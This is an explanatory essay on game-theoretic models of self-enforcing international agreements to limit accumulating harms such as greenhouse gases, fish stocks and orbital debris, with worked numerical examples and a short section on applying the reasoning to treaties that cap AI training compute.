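# Self-enforcing international agreements to limit an accumulating harm: greenhouse gases and AI training compute

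## Accumulating harms and agreements that nobody enforces

A self-enforcing international agreement is one that each party prefers to keep even though no outside body will punish it for breaking the agreement. Governments depend on such agreements whenever a harm crosses borders, because no court or police force can compel a state to honour a treaty. Economists have studied the problem mainly for greenhouse gases, where every country adds to a total that none controls. Since the mid-2010s, other researchers have asked whether similar reasoning applies to limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In both fields the question is how strict a limit can be before some party would rather break it, and whether the limit that is best for all countries together is stricter than that.

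Harstad (2024) argues in *On International Cooperation* that the two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, are too few to learn from without theory. Most work in the field therefore uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Stocks that fade and stocks that do not

A stock externality is a harm to others that depends on the accumulated total of past actions, not only on today's actions. One line describes how the total changes:

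next stock = σ × stock + total emissions

Total emissions are the sum over all countries in the period. The persistence, σ (sigma), is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next, and it lies between 0 and 1. Harstad builds his models on the same rule and writes q_G for σ. (His text describes q_G as the fraction that depreciates, but in his equation it multiplies the old stock, so it is the fraction that survives.)

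Noise is a flow harm, with σ = 0, because yesterday's noise adds nothing to today's. Methane, a greenhouse gas that lasts about twelve years in the air on average, is a decaying stock with an annual σ of roughly 0.92. If the world emits a constant amount E each year, the stock of such a gas climbs until yearly decay equals yearly emissions. Setting next year's stock equal to this year's in the equation gives that level as E/(1 − σ), or 12.5 years' worth of emissions for methane. Halving emissions eventually halves the stock. A purely cumulative stock has σ = 1 and keeps growing until emissions fall to zero.

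Persistence also determines how much damage one unit of emissions does over its life. Suppose each unit of the stock does damage d to a country per year. A unit emitted now leaves σ units next year, σ² the year after, and so on. Economists discount future damage by a factor δ (delta), the value today of one unit of payoff next year. A patient country has a δ close to 1. The present value of the damage from one unit is d(1 + δσ + δ²σ² + …) = d/(1 − δσ). With δ = 0.95 and d = 1, the three kinds of harm compare as follows.

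| Harm | σ | Stock after 100 years of one unit a year | Share left 30 years after emissions stop | Lifetime damage of one unit, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Methane | 0.92 | 12.5 | 8% | 7.9 |
| Purely cumulative stock | 1 | 100 | 100% | 20 |

### Why carbon dioxide is close to the cumulative case

Carbon dioxide in the air declines if no more is added, because oceans and plants absorb some of it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concentration rose by 15.6 parts per million between 2019 and 2025. Emissions in those six years were roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, which would have raised the concentration by about twice as much if all the gas had stayed in the air.

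After emissions stop, the temperature stays near where the emissions left it for many decades, because two effects roughly cancel. The ocean and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the surface, while the deep ocean gradually warms and takes up less heat, which warms the surface. Warming is thus roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a model of warming can set σ at or very near 1.

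Because warming is proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, each temperature limit corresponds to a total quantity of emissions. The part not yet emitted is the remaining carbon budget. The article *International in 2026* traces the idea to the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The article gives the total for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C of warming as 2,890 billion tonnes, of which 2,390 billion had been emitted by 2019, leaving 500 billion.

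*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the November 2026 release of the Global Carbon Project, an international group that keeps the world's carbon accounts, puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. The group projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 billion from changes in land use such as deforestation. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. In the key findings of the Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), Forster's team gives a budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for only an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 30 billion tonnes, less than one year's emissions.

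These estimates are uncertain. The 130 billion tonnes is unchanged from a year earlier, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker explains that a reassessment found human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which nearly offset the year's emissions. If negotiators wrote the budget into a treaty, they would be dividing up a quantity that can shift by a year's emissions from one update to the next.

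The straight line itself holds up better. A year earlier the Global Carbon Project had published budgets of 170, 525 and 1,055 billion tonnes for 1.5, 1.7 and 2°C. Those budgets are now out of date, but the differences between them still work out to about 1,770 billion tonnes per degree, both from 1.5 to 1.7°C and from 1.7 to 2°C. At that rate, current emissions would add about 0.24°C per decade. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The comparison is rough because their figure also includes gases other than carbon dioxide and the loss of cooling from cleaner air.

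Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, though Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. It attributes the dip largely to the oil shock that followed the Iran conflict. Emissions from land use rose by more than fossil emissions fell, so the yearly total still reached a record. Even a clear fall in that total would only have slowed the growth of the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere. No country can stop that growth alone. China produces 32% of fossil emissions, the largest share, and if it stopped tomorrow, the other 68% would still accumulate.

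### What each country wants, and what it will do

Game theorists treat each country as a single decision-maker with a payoff. In Harstad's model, a country's payoff in each period is its benefit from using energy, minus the damage the stock does to it, minus its spending on clean technology. The payoff excludes damage to other countries. Each country maximises the sum of its present and future payoffs, with future payoffs discounted by a factor of δ for each period of delay.

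With damage proportional to the stock, a country acting for itself emits until the benefit of one more unit falls to d/(1 − δσ), that unit's lifetime damage to the country. Business as usual is the equilibrium in which every country does this. The efficient limit is the emission path that maximises the weighted sum of all countries' payoffs. If there are n identical countries with equal weights, each should stop sooner, when the benefit of one more unit equals n × d/(1 − δσ), the unit's lifetime damage to all countries. The gap between business as usual and the efficient limit grows with the number of countries.

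An example with two countries, each choosing whether to emit, shows why the gap is hard to close. Suppose each country has a payoff of 2 if neither emits. Emitting gives the emitter an extra 3 and does lifetime damage worth 2 to each of the two countries. The table lists country A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B emits |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A emits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

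If B restrains, A gets 3 by emitting and 2 by restraining. If B emits, A gets 1 by emitting and 0 by restraining. A does better by emitting in either case, and so does B. Both therefore emit and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had restrained. Both emitting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, and a signed promise to restrain does not change these payoffs.

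The result in this example depends heavily on how long the pollutant lasts. The damage of 2 could come from a harm of 0.1 a year that never fades, because at δ = 0.95 the discounted total of a permanent harm is twenty times its yearly amount. If the same pollutant faded as fast as methane, its lifetime damage would drop to about 0.8 per country. Both countries would then do better if both emitted (about 3.4 each), so they would have no reason to negotiate a limit.

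Suppose the two countries face the original table every year, with no known end. Past emissions continue to do harm, but nothing either country does today changes that, so the choice is the same each year. Suppose also that both countries restrain emissions as long as nobody has ever emitted, and otherwise emit forever. This is a reversion threat, in which all countries return to business as usual if one cheats. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later year (1 instead of 2). If it values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, those later losses are worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. It gains nothing by cheating if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. A country that values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's is far above that threshold.

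Other countries may take time to discover cheating, and as Harstad points out, a country that defects can expect them to keep their promises until they observe it. If discovery takes k years, the defector gains 1 in each of those years and loses 1 in each year after, so the condition for restraint becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.95, the condition holds for delays of up to thirteen years.

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. A country might threaten to ruin its own economy if the other breaches the agreement, and as long as nobody tested the threat, it and the compliance it secured would form a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no country gains by departing from its strategy after any history, including one in which someone has cheated. The threat to resume emitting meets this requirement, because once both countries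 have gone back to emitting, neither gains by restraining alone. But they might agree to call off the punishment, since both lose by it, and a separate literature later developed around that objection.

Many equilibria are subgame-perfect. Emitting for ever from the first year is one of them, whatever the value of δ. Harstad writes that one response is to suppose that negotiations let countries settle on the best of these equilibria. Folk theorems then imply that countries can attain the efficient limit if they are patient enough. If they are less patient than that, the best self-enforcing agreement allows more emissions than the efficient limit, though possibly fewer than business as usual.

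The other response is to allow only Markov strategies, which depend on the current stock and not on who did what in the past. A country that follows one may react to a larger stock, but it cannot single out a breach and punish it. In the two-country example, the simplest Markov equilibrium is for both to emit every year. The restriction is convenient, and it also has some experimental support. Harstad cites laboratory experiments in which people often play this way when a game is dynamic and complicated. Markov strategies can also produce very bad outcomes. Where damage rises faster than the stock, a country may emit more than it would in a one-off game, because it expects the larger stock to make the others cut back later. An economist who assumes Markov strategies rules out self-enforcement, and so has to assume that countries can bind themselves to whatever caps they sign.

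### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

So far "self-enforcing" has meant that members of an agreement prefer keeping it to breaking it. Much of the literature on environmental treaties instead uses the word to mean that countries choose to join and to stay. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace the test for this kind of participation to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Members are assumed to choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

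The two usages lead to seemingly contradictory conclusions. Models of participation typically yield treaties of two to four countries, while models of compliance can yield an efficient treaty that includes everyone. The numbers from the table produce both results with ten countries instead of two. Emitting still benefits the emitter by 3 and harms every country by 2.

All ten countries restrain under the threat of a return to business as usual. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year, as before, but now loses 17 in each later year, because it regains its own benefit of 3 and suffers damage of 20 from ten emitters. The threat deters cheating for any δ above 1/18, so even very impatient countries would comply.

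If one of the ten countries leaves and the other nine carry on as a group, each unit they hold back still spares them 18 in damage and costs 3. They therefore keep restraining, and the country that left is better off by 1 every year. The same temptation exists in every smaller treaty down to three members. In a treaty of two, it disappears because one departure would leave a single member with no reason to restrain. The stable treaty therefore has two members, and it would have two even if there were a hundred countries.

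Both calculations use the same payoffs and patience, but they differ in what the remaining countries do after one leaves. In the compliance model they all give up, while in the participation model they adjust and continue. Grabisch and colleagues likewise attribute the small coalitions found across the literature to the stability tests, and the all-inclusive treaty to the assumption that any deviation destroys the agreement. They doubt that harsh trigger strategies are easy to apply between states. The example gives that doubt some support, since nine countries that went back to emitting to punish the tenth would give up a large joint gain. Some models fall between these two, with a country that is considering leaving working out who else would leave after it.

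Membership and compliance also differ in timing. In Harstad's account, a country decides whether to join at the beginning of the game, but decides whether to comply every day, and each time it could cheat for a period without being detected. He concludes that compliance can be more demanding than membership. A treaty may therefore fail even after every country has joined, because members break it. If all members comply, the treaty may still cover very little of the harm because of the participation problem, which is a country's incentive to stay outside an agreement and benefit from the restraint of others.

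### The AI version of the question

In the AI version, states would agree to limit either the capability of AI systems or their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train them (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Neither quantity clearly behaves like emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, and it adds to a stock that scientists can measure. For AI, one would have to specify what accumulates, whether it fades, and whether the harm falls on everyone or mainly on the states that hold back. States may also have much less time to respond to cheating. The agreement in the two-country example can tolerate thirteen years of secret emissions, but a state that secretly trained a far more capable system might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals could detect the breach and respond.

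## 1980–1993: the first games over a shared stock

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same waters. Their problem is a version of the emissions problem in reverse, because each country takes from a common stock while a polluter adds to one. The fish left uncaught each year breed and become the next year's stock. Both countries use Markov strategies, so each sets its catch by the current stock alone.

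In their example, a country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, and next year's stock is the number of fish left raised to a power a between 0 and 1. Stocks are measured relative to the unfished stock, which is set to 1. Each country fishes until one more fish caught is worth as much to it as one more fish left. With a = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, each country stops when the fish left equal about 0.9 times its own catch. A single manager acting for both countries would leave about 0.9 times their combined catch.

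The two countries therefore leave 31% of the stock each year, while the manager would leave 47.5%. In the long run the stock settles at the same fractions of its unfished size. Because the countries overfish, their yearly catch ends up 14% below what the manager would take. Each would gain if both held back, but a country that leaves a fish gives up the whole fish and shares its offspring with the rival.

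Later work on the same fishery, such as Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987), let countries respond to each other's past catches, but the first pollution games used only Markov strategies.

### The pollution game

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1992), in *International aspects of pollution control*, and Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, a working paper that a journal published in 1993, replaced the fish with a pollutant. Both papers use a differential game, which is a game in continuous time. In Dockner and Long's notation, a country that emits E while the stock is P receives, per year,

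AE − E²/2 − sP²/2

The first two terms give the benefit from emitting, which grows more slowly as emissions rise and peaks at E = A. The last term is the damage, which rises with the square of the stock. Total emissions add to the stock, and a fraction k of it decays each year. Countries discount the future at a yearly rate r. A small k corresponds to a persistence σ near 1, and a small r to a discount factor near 1.

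One more unit of emissions gives the emitter a benefit of A − E. At a steady stock, it also causes each country sP of damage a year. Its lifetime damage to one country is therefore sP/(r + k), the continuous-time version of d/(1 − δσ) in the previous section.

With n countries, the condition for the efficient limit becomes A − E = n × sP/(r + k). In the long run total emissions must also equal natural removal, nE = kP. The two conditions together give the efficient long-run stock:

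P = nA(r + k) / (k(r + k) + n²s)

With n = 2 this is Dockner and Long's formula. In an open-loop equilibrium, each country instead commits at the start to a schedule of emissions for all future years, choosing the best schedule given everyone else's. Each country counts only its own damage, so n²s in the formula becomes ns and the long-run stock is larger.

Governments can rarely bind their successors to a schedule. The alternative is a feedback equilibrium, in which countries use Markov strategies, setting their emissions according to the current stock. The simplest feedback rule is linear, with every country cutting its emissions by a fixed amount for each extra unit of stock. Dockner and Long found that exactly one linear rule is an equilibrium with a stable stock, and that it leads to more pollution than cooperation does.

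Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) give a sense of scale in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*. They assume five equal "major powers", a discount rate of 1.5%, natural removal of 0.1% a year and a current stock of 500 billion tonnes of carbon. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) They also assume, rather than derive, an efficient long-run stock of 1,000 billion tonnes. With these parameters, the model gives the following results.

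| How the five powers behave | Total emissions now (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Long-run stock (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all damage | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cooperate | 4.1 | 1,000 |
| Commit to separate schedules | 8.3 | 3,600 |
| React to the stock by the linear rule | 8.5 | 3,700 |

The stock would take centuries to approach these levels, and Jaakkola and Wagener warn against reading so simple a model literally.

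### Why a linear reaction makes pollution worse

Under the linear rule, countries emit less as the stock grows. So if one country cuts its emissions, the stock is lower than it would have been, and the others respond by emitting more. Dockner and Long trace part of the extra pollution to this response. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw likewise found that governments unable to commit in advance set lower emission charges, clean up less and pollute more.

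From one country's point of view, the others' response acts like faster natural removal. Suppose the others together change their yearly emissions by g units for each extra unit of stock. A unit emitted today then fades at rate k − g, and its lifetime damage to the emitter is sP/(r + k − g). While g is zero under committed schedules, it is negative under the linear rule, so each country expects its own emissions to harm it less and emits more.

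In the five-power example, when one power emits a tonne less, the other four together emit about 0.0012 tonnes more each year. The effect of its restraint therefore fades by 0.22% a year instead of 0.1%. With a discount rate of 1.5%, this faster fading lowers the lifetime damage a power counts from each tonne by only about 7%. Most of the gap between 1,000 and 3,700 billion tonnes arises because each power counts only a fifth of the harm.

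The difference between committing and reacting also depends on damage rising faster than the stock. If damage is proportional to the stock, each additional unit does the same harm at any level, so countries have no reason to adjust as the stock changes. Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025), in *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, use proportional damage in a two-country climate model. Their equilibrium with committed schedules is also Markov-perfect, meaning that it remains an equilibrium from every stock level when countries can react to the current stock.

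### Dockner and Long's non-linear strategies

The linear rule is only one of many equilibria. Dockner and Long looked for others with a method that Tsutsui and Mino had devised in 1990 for competing firms. Requiring each country to respond optimally to the other gives a differential equation for the emissions rule with infinitely many solutions. The nonlinear solutions lead to a wide range of long-run stocks. If the discount rate is low enough, some of these stocks are arbitrarily close to the efficient one.

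This was a surprise because the countries keep no record of who emitted what, and nobody announces a punishment. The deterrent comes from the slope of the rule. Near the steady stock, countries following a curved rule may both emit more when the stock is higher, which makes g positive. A unit of pollution then leads the other country to emit more and takes longer to fade, so the country that emitted it suffers more.

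For two countries, the efficient outcome requires each to act as if its emissions did twice the damage they do to it alone. The formula gives that result when g = (r + k)/2. But g, the steepness of the rule, must also be less than k/2. Otherwise, if the stock rises a little above its steady level, the two countries' extra emissions will match or exceed the extra natural removal, and the stock will never come back down. Because (r + k)/2 is above this limit whenever r is positive and approaches it only as r approaches zero, the result needs very patient countries.

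Dockner and Long state the lowest stock that their curved rules can hold stable as a long expression, which simplifies to

P = 2A(2r + k) / (k(2r + k) + 4s)

This is the efficient stock for a planner who discounts the future at twice the true rate, or at n times the true rate when there are n countries. Jaakkola and Wagener's five powers would therefore do no better than a planner with a discount rate of 7.5%. That gives a stock of 3,450 billion tonnes, only slightly below the 3,700 billion under the linear rule. These smooth rules work poorly for carbon dioxide, because natural removal is so slow that it leaves almost no room for a stable rule that slopes upwards.

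Dockner and Long warned against concluding that countries can do without an environmental policy. Their model assumes identical countries, complete information and no chance events. Because there are so many equilibria, both governments must also happen to choose matching rules. Another defect is that each curved rule covers only some levels of the stock.

### The dispute over starting stocks

Rubio and Casino (2002), in *A note on cooperative versus non-cooperative strategies in international pollution control*, showed that Dockner and Long's conclusion holds only if the stock starts above the efficient level and falls towards it. If the stock starts below that level, the method for constructing the curved rules runs into difficulty. By Jaakkola and Wagener's figures, the climate is in this second position, with a current stock of 500 billion tonnes and an efficient level of 1,000 billion.

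Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, point out that even if the stock starts at a level the rule covers, a country could push it to one where the rule is undefined. Nobody can calculate what the country would gain or lose by doing this, so nobody can show that following the rule is its best choice. By this standard, many of the equilibria found in the early 1990s were unproven.

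One response is to accept only rules that are defined at every level of the stock and have no jumps. With the parameters of the five-power example, only the linear rule meets both conditions. Economists have tended to use it anyway because it is easy to solve, though Boucekkine and colleagues note that more efficient equilibria may also exist.

Jaakkola and Wagener instead allowed jumps, where a rule changes abruptly at some level of the stock. They worked out what each country receives when a rule jumps, and then derived the conditions that any equilibrium among identical countries must meet. In their calibrated example, the best such equilibrium closes between 50 and 100% of the payoff gap between the linear rule and full cooperation. Many of the older partial rules also remain valid as pieces of complete rules with jumps.

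### A threshold in place of a record

The best equilibria depend on a threshold in the stock. With the parameters above, one equilibrium that satisfies Jaakkola and Wagener's conditions has its threshold at the efficient stock of 1,000 billion tonnes. The five powers together emit about 9 billion tonnes a year for some sixty years. When the stock reaches the threshold, they cut emissions to 1 billion tonnes a year, which natural removal exactly offsets, and keep them there. If the stock goes higher, all five emit more and the stock drifts towards 3,700 billion tonnes.

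At the threshold, one more unit of emissions would bring a power a benefit of 1.8 in the model's units and direct lifetime damage of only 0.36, so without the threat it would emit. The others' response raises its total loss to 1.8, leaving it nothing to gain. The threat multiplies the damage by five, the factor needed to make each power take into account the harm to all five.

Slow natural removal does not weaken this threat because, unlike the threat in the smooth rules, it does not depend on the stock returning after a disturbance. But it does not restrain emissions before the stock reaches the threshold. If one power holds back early, the others will use the room it leaves below the threshold. Total emissions start at 8.8 billion tonnes a year, slightly more than under the linear rule and more than twice the efficient 4.1. From today's stock, this equilibrium closes only about half of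 the gap in payoffs, even though it ends at the efficient stock.

In 2020 Jaakkola and Wagener claimed that the continuous rule was the worst symmetric equilibrium from any starting stock. In their 2026 version, they qualify this claim by including equilibria in which all countries emit heavily because no single country could stop the stock rising, even by cutting its own emissions to zero. From a high enough stock, these equilibria are worse than the linear rule. Dutta and Radner (2009), in *A strategic analysis of global warming*, found similar "greenhouse traps".

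Because the game has both good and bad equilibria, Jaakkola and Wagener suggest that climate negotiations are about coordinating on a good one. This view is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, since a country that expects the others to follow the rule of a good equilibrium will follow it too. But nothing in the model makes countries expect that rule rather than another.

The threshold would also be hard to agree on. Because the response depends only on the stock, an unexpected release of carbon from thawing soils would trigger it just as cheating would. The model leaves out such accidents. Governments would also need to agree on when the stock had reached the threshold, and revisions like those to the carbon budget would make that harder.

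The countries also might not let the drift happen. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that all their equilibria include stocks from which the countries would jointly prefer to start again. If the stock reached 1,010 billion tonnes, all five powers would do better to declare 1,010 the new threshold than to let the stock climb to 3,700. A power that expects a new threshold has much less reason to respect the first one.

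## 1987–2008: why theory predicted small treaties, and what the ozone and Kyoto treaties did

The first game-theory models of pollution compared a world in which every country acts alone with one in which all act together. They left out each government's choice of whether to join a treaty. Finus (2008) traces the study of that choice to a handful of papers from 1989 to 1994.

In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett counted more than 140 international environmental agreements. About 150 countries had signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity. He asked whether such agreements secure the full gains from cooperation or merely record what countries would have done anyway.

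### The membership game

The standard answer comes from two papers, Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (a 1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In this kind of model, countries first decide whether to join a treaty and then choose their emission cuts. The treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

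The FAO report contains a version that needs only a little algebra. There are N identical countries. If a country cuts its emissions by q and all countries together cut theirs by Q, the country's payoff is

bQ − cq²/2

Here b is the benefit to each country of one unit of cuts anywhere, and c determines how fast the cost of each further unit rises. A country acting alone cuts until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals b, so it cuts b/c. A member of a coalition of k countries counts the benefit to all k members, so it cuts kb/c. Outsiders cut b/c whatever the coalition does, because an extra unit is worth b to them at any total Q.

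Suppose a member of a coalition of k leaves. It now cuts b/c instead of kb/c, which saves it (b²/c) × (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Its own cuts fall by (k − 1)b/c. The k − 1 countries that remain have one beneficiary fewer to consider, so each of them cuts b/c less, and their cuts also fall by (k − 1)b/c in total. The departing country therefore loses 2(k − 1)b²/c in benefits. Staying pays only if

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

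This simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so at most three countries cooperate. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the penalty grows only linearly. The limit is the same whether N, the number of countries in the world, is 5 or 200, because the outsiders never change what they do.

Barrett's numerical example has ten countries, with b = 10 and c = 0.25.

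| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With two members in the treaty, a third country gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty of three closes 12% of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. With 200 countries, the same formula gives a share of 0.03%.

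The model does not determine which three countries sign, and every country would rather be one of the seven outsiders. Barrett notes that this problem eases when countries differ, because some then gain more from joining than others.

### Large treaties that gain little

The stable coalition size of three depends on the payoff formula. When Barrett assumed that each extra cut brings less benefit as total cuts rise, the stable coalition could include any number of countries, from none to all, depending on the parameters. But when there were many countries, a treaty with many members formed only if full cooperation was barely better than none.

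A simpler game, from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997), shows why. Each country either cooperates or does not. In one case, each country that cooperates bears some cost and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Members of a treaty will cooperate if their number exceeds that cost. For a treaty of 200 countries to hold, one country's departure must make the other 199 stop cooperating, since otherwise the departing country keeps nearly all the benefits and bears no cost. The cost must therefore be at least 199 but less than 200. Each country then receives 200 in benefits at a cost of at least 199, so the treaty's net gain is at most half a percent of its gross benefit.

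If the cost were 20 instead, each country would gain 180 from full cooperation. But if one country left, the other 199 would still gain 179 each by continuing to cooperate, so a threat to stop would not be credible.

Barrett concludes that the main difficulty is getting countries to participate, not getting members to comply. The worst a member can do to the others is behave as if it had left, so a punishment large enough to keep it from leaving is also large enough to keep it from cheating. This reasoning rests on the assumption that cheating is as visible as leaving. Harstad considered a country that cheats for a time without being detected, and reached the opposite conclusion, that compliance can be harder to secure than membership.

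The ten-country example favors treaties in one respect, because its outsiders do not react to what members do. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) point out in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that countries are more tempted to stay out when there is leakage, meaning that outsiders emit more because members emit less. The linear rule in Dockner and Long's pollution game produces the same kind of response. Carraro and Siniscalco found that large coalitions can be stable where one country's emissions have little effect on the others, but in those cases there is also less for a treaty to achieve.

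### What the others do after one country leaves

In Barrett's game, the members of a treaty keep cooperating after one leaves. From 1992, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens developed an approach in which the remaining members all go back to acting alone.

Their stability condition is the γ-core (gamma-core), which *The w-value* (Fan and Wang, 2025) defines formally. A division of the payoff from full cooperation is in the γ-core if every possible group of countries gets at least what it could get by leaving together, with everyone else acting individually. In Barrett's example, an equal division gives each country 20,000. A country that left alone would get 3,800, and even nine countries that left together would get only 16,600 each. The equal division is therefore in the γ-core, and the full treaty is stable in this sense.

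The nine remaining countries would have good reason not to disband, since each would get 16,600 if they kept their treaty and 3,800 if they disbanded. In *Game Theory and Climate Change*, Chander defends the assumption that they would disband with a game in which countries return to negotiations whenever they all end up acting alone, so disbanding reopens talks that can still produce the full treaty. Chander acknowledges that the full treaty is not an equilibrium if countries have only one chance to negotiate. A delay in reopening talks also matters for a cumulative harm, because whatever countries emit in the meantime stays in the stock.

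A country might instead consider whether other members would leave after it did. Grabisch and colleagues credit Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis with introducing such farsighted countries to the study of treaties. With Barrett's numbers, a treaty of three is stable and a treaty of four is not. A member of a treaty of five can therefore foresee that if it leaves, one of the remaining four will leave too. It would get 6,200 outside the resulting treaty of three, less than the 7,000 it gets by staying, so a treaty of five is stable. Treaties of six and seven are unstable because a member that left would end up outside a treaty of five with 11,800, more than it gets inside. A treaty of eight is stable because its members get 13,600, more than they would get by leaving.

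With the same ten countries and payoffs, the treaty has three members if the others carry on after a departure, eight if countries foresee a chain of departures, and ten if any departure dissolves it. The treaty of eight closes 76% of the gap to full cooperation. With 200 countries, the largest treaty of this kind would have 161 members.

Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, built farsightedness into a model of the world economy and climate. Countries in the model can also leave in groups, and several coalitions can exist at once. They could solve for the coalitions exactly in the version where governments are very patient and exhaustible fossil fuel is the only energy source. In that version, with fewer than 78 countries, each coalition's size is a number in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, where each number from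 7 onwards is the sum of the three before it.

In these models, to see that leaving a treaty of 44 countries would be a mistake, a government has to work through a long series of hypothetical departures and trust that every other government has done the same. If the other governments are short-sighted, this reasoning no longer prevents departures.

### Membership when the stock changes

In Barrett's ten-country example, countries cut emissions only once and pollution does not accumulate. In a 2007 model by Rubio and Ulph, countries decide each period whether to be members, and the size of the treaty changes with the stock of pollution until both stop changing. Because the countries are identical and outsiders do better than members, Rubio and Ulph choose the members at random each period.

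They found that a treaty that starts when the stock is low loses members as the stock rises towards its long-run level, and that membership is smaller when the stock does more damage. Their model therefore reproduces Barrett's pattern over time: a treaty has fewer members when cooperation would achieve more.

In 2008, De Zeeuw added a stock of accumulated emissions to the farsighted version and let countries adjust their emissions only gradually. According to Vosooghi and colleagues, the size of a stable treaty in his simulations depended on the cost of adjusting emissions relative to the damage from climate change.

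Chander extends the core approach to a stock as well. He requires that no group of countries would gain by withdrawing at any later stage, whatever has happened before, and proves that such agreements exist. Unless the countries are identical, the agreements require some countries to pay others.

### Payments to join

Members can usually afford to pay an outsider to join. In Barrett's example, a fourth country loses 600 by joining a treaty of three, while each of the three members gains 1,000. If each member pays it 200, the fourth country breaks even and each member still gains 800. But each original member would then get 5,400 by staying and 6,200 by leaving, if the other three countries kept the treaty. The payments therefore sustain a treaty of four only if the original members cannot leave.

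In the journal version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found that payments combined with some form of commitment can bring every country into an agreement. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that such commitment contradicts the idea of a self-enforcing agreement, and credits Carraro and Siniscalco with making the same point.

Payments can achieve more when countries differ. In *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, Singer and Musacchio (2010) applied the membership game to dead satellites left in orbit, which also accumulate. They simulated twelve nations with very different launch rates and let members pay each other so that each received at least what it would get by leaving on its own. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable. The best stable coalition combined the three nations with the most launches and the three with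 the fewest, and removed 46% as many satellites as full cooperation would.

### A cost of leaving

Grabisch and colleagues model commitment as a penalty for leaving a coalition, either a sum of money or damage to a country's reputation. As the coalition forms, one country joins or leaves at each step, and countries that would gain more by moving are more likely to move. Without a penalty, no coalition of more than two countries lasts.

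In their example, pollution harms only three of the four countries. The fourth gets a payoff of 4.50 on its own. In a treaty of all four, its payoff falls to 3.08 because it has to cut emissions for the others' benefit. It will leave unless the cost of leaving is at least 1.42. At that cost, no member would leave any coalition, so the full treaty is stable.

Even so, the full treaty forms with a probability of only 19%. In the other cases, two of the harmed countries form a coalition and no third country wants to join it. Members stay because leaving would make them worse off, but this gives other countries no reason to join. The full treaty forms only if the unharmed country starts the process. It does so because, by a convention of the model, a country's entire payoff counts as its gain from forming a coalition of one.

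The paper also proposes dividing the coalition's total payoff by giving each country the amount it added when it joined. On average across the sequences that lead to the full treaty, each of the three harmed countries gives up 0.47 and the fourth receives 1.42, which brings it back to the 4.50 it had on its own. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should therefore prefer these sequences. But by their figures, each harmed country could then gain about 0.4 by leaving, so the treaty would still need a deterrent to leaving, though a smaller one.

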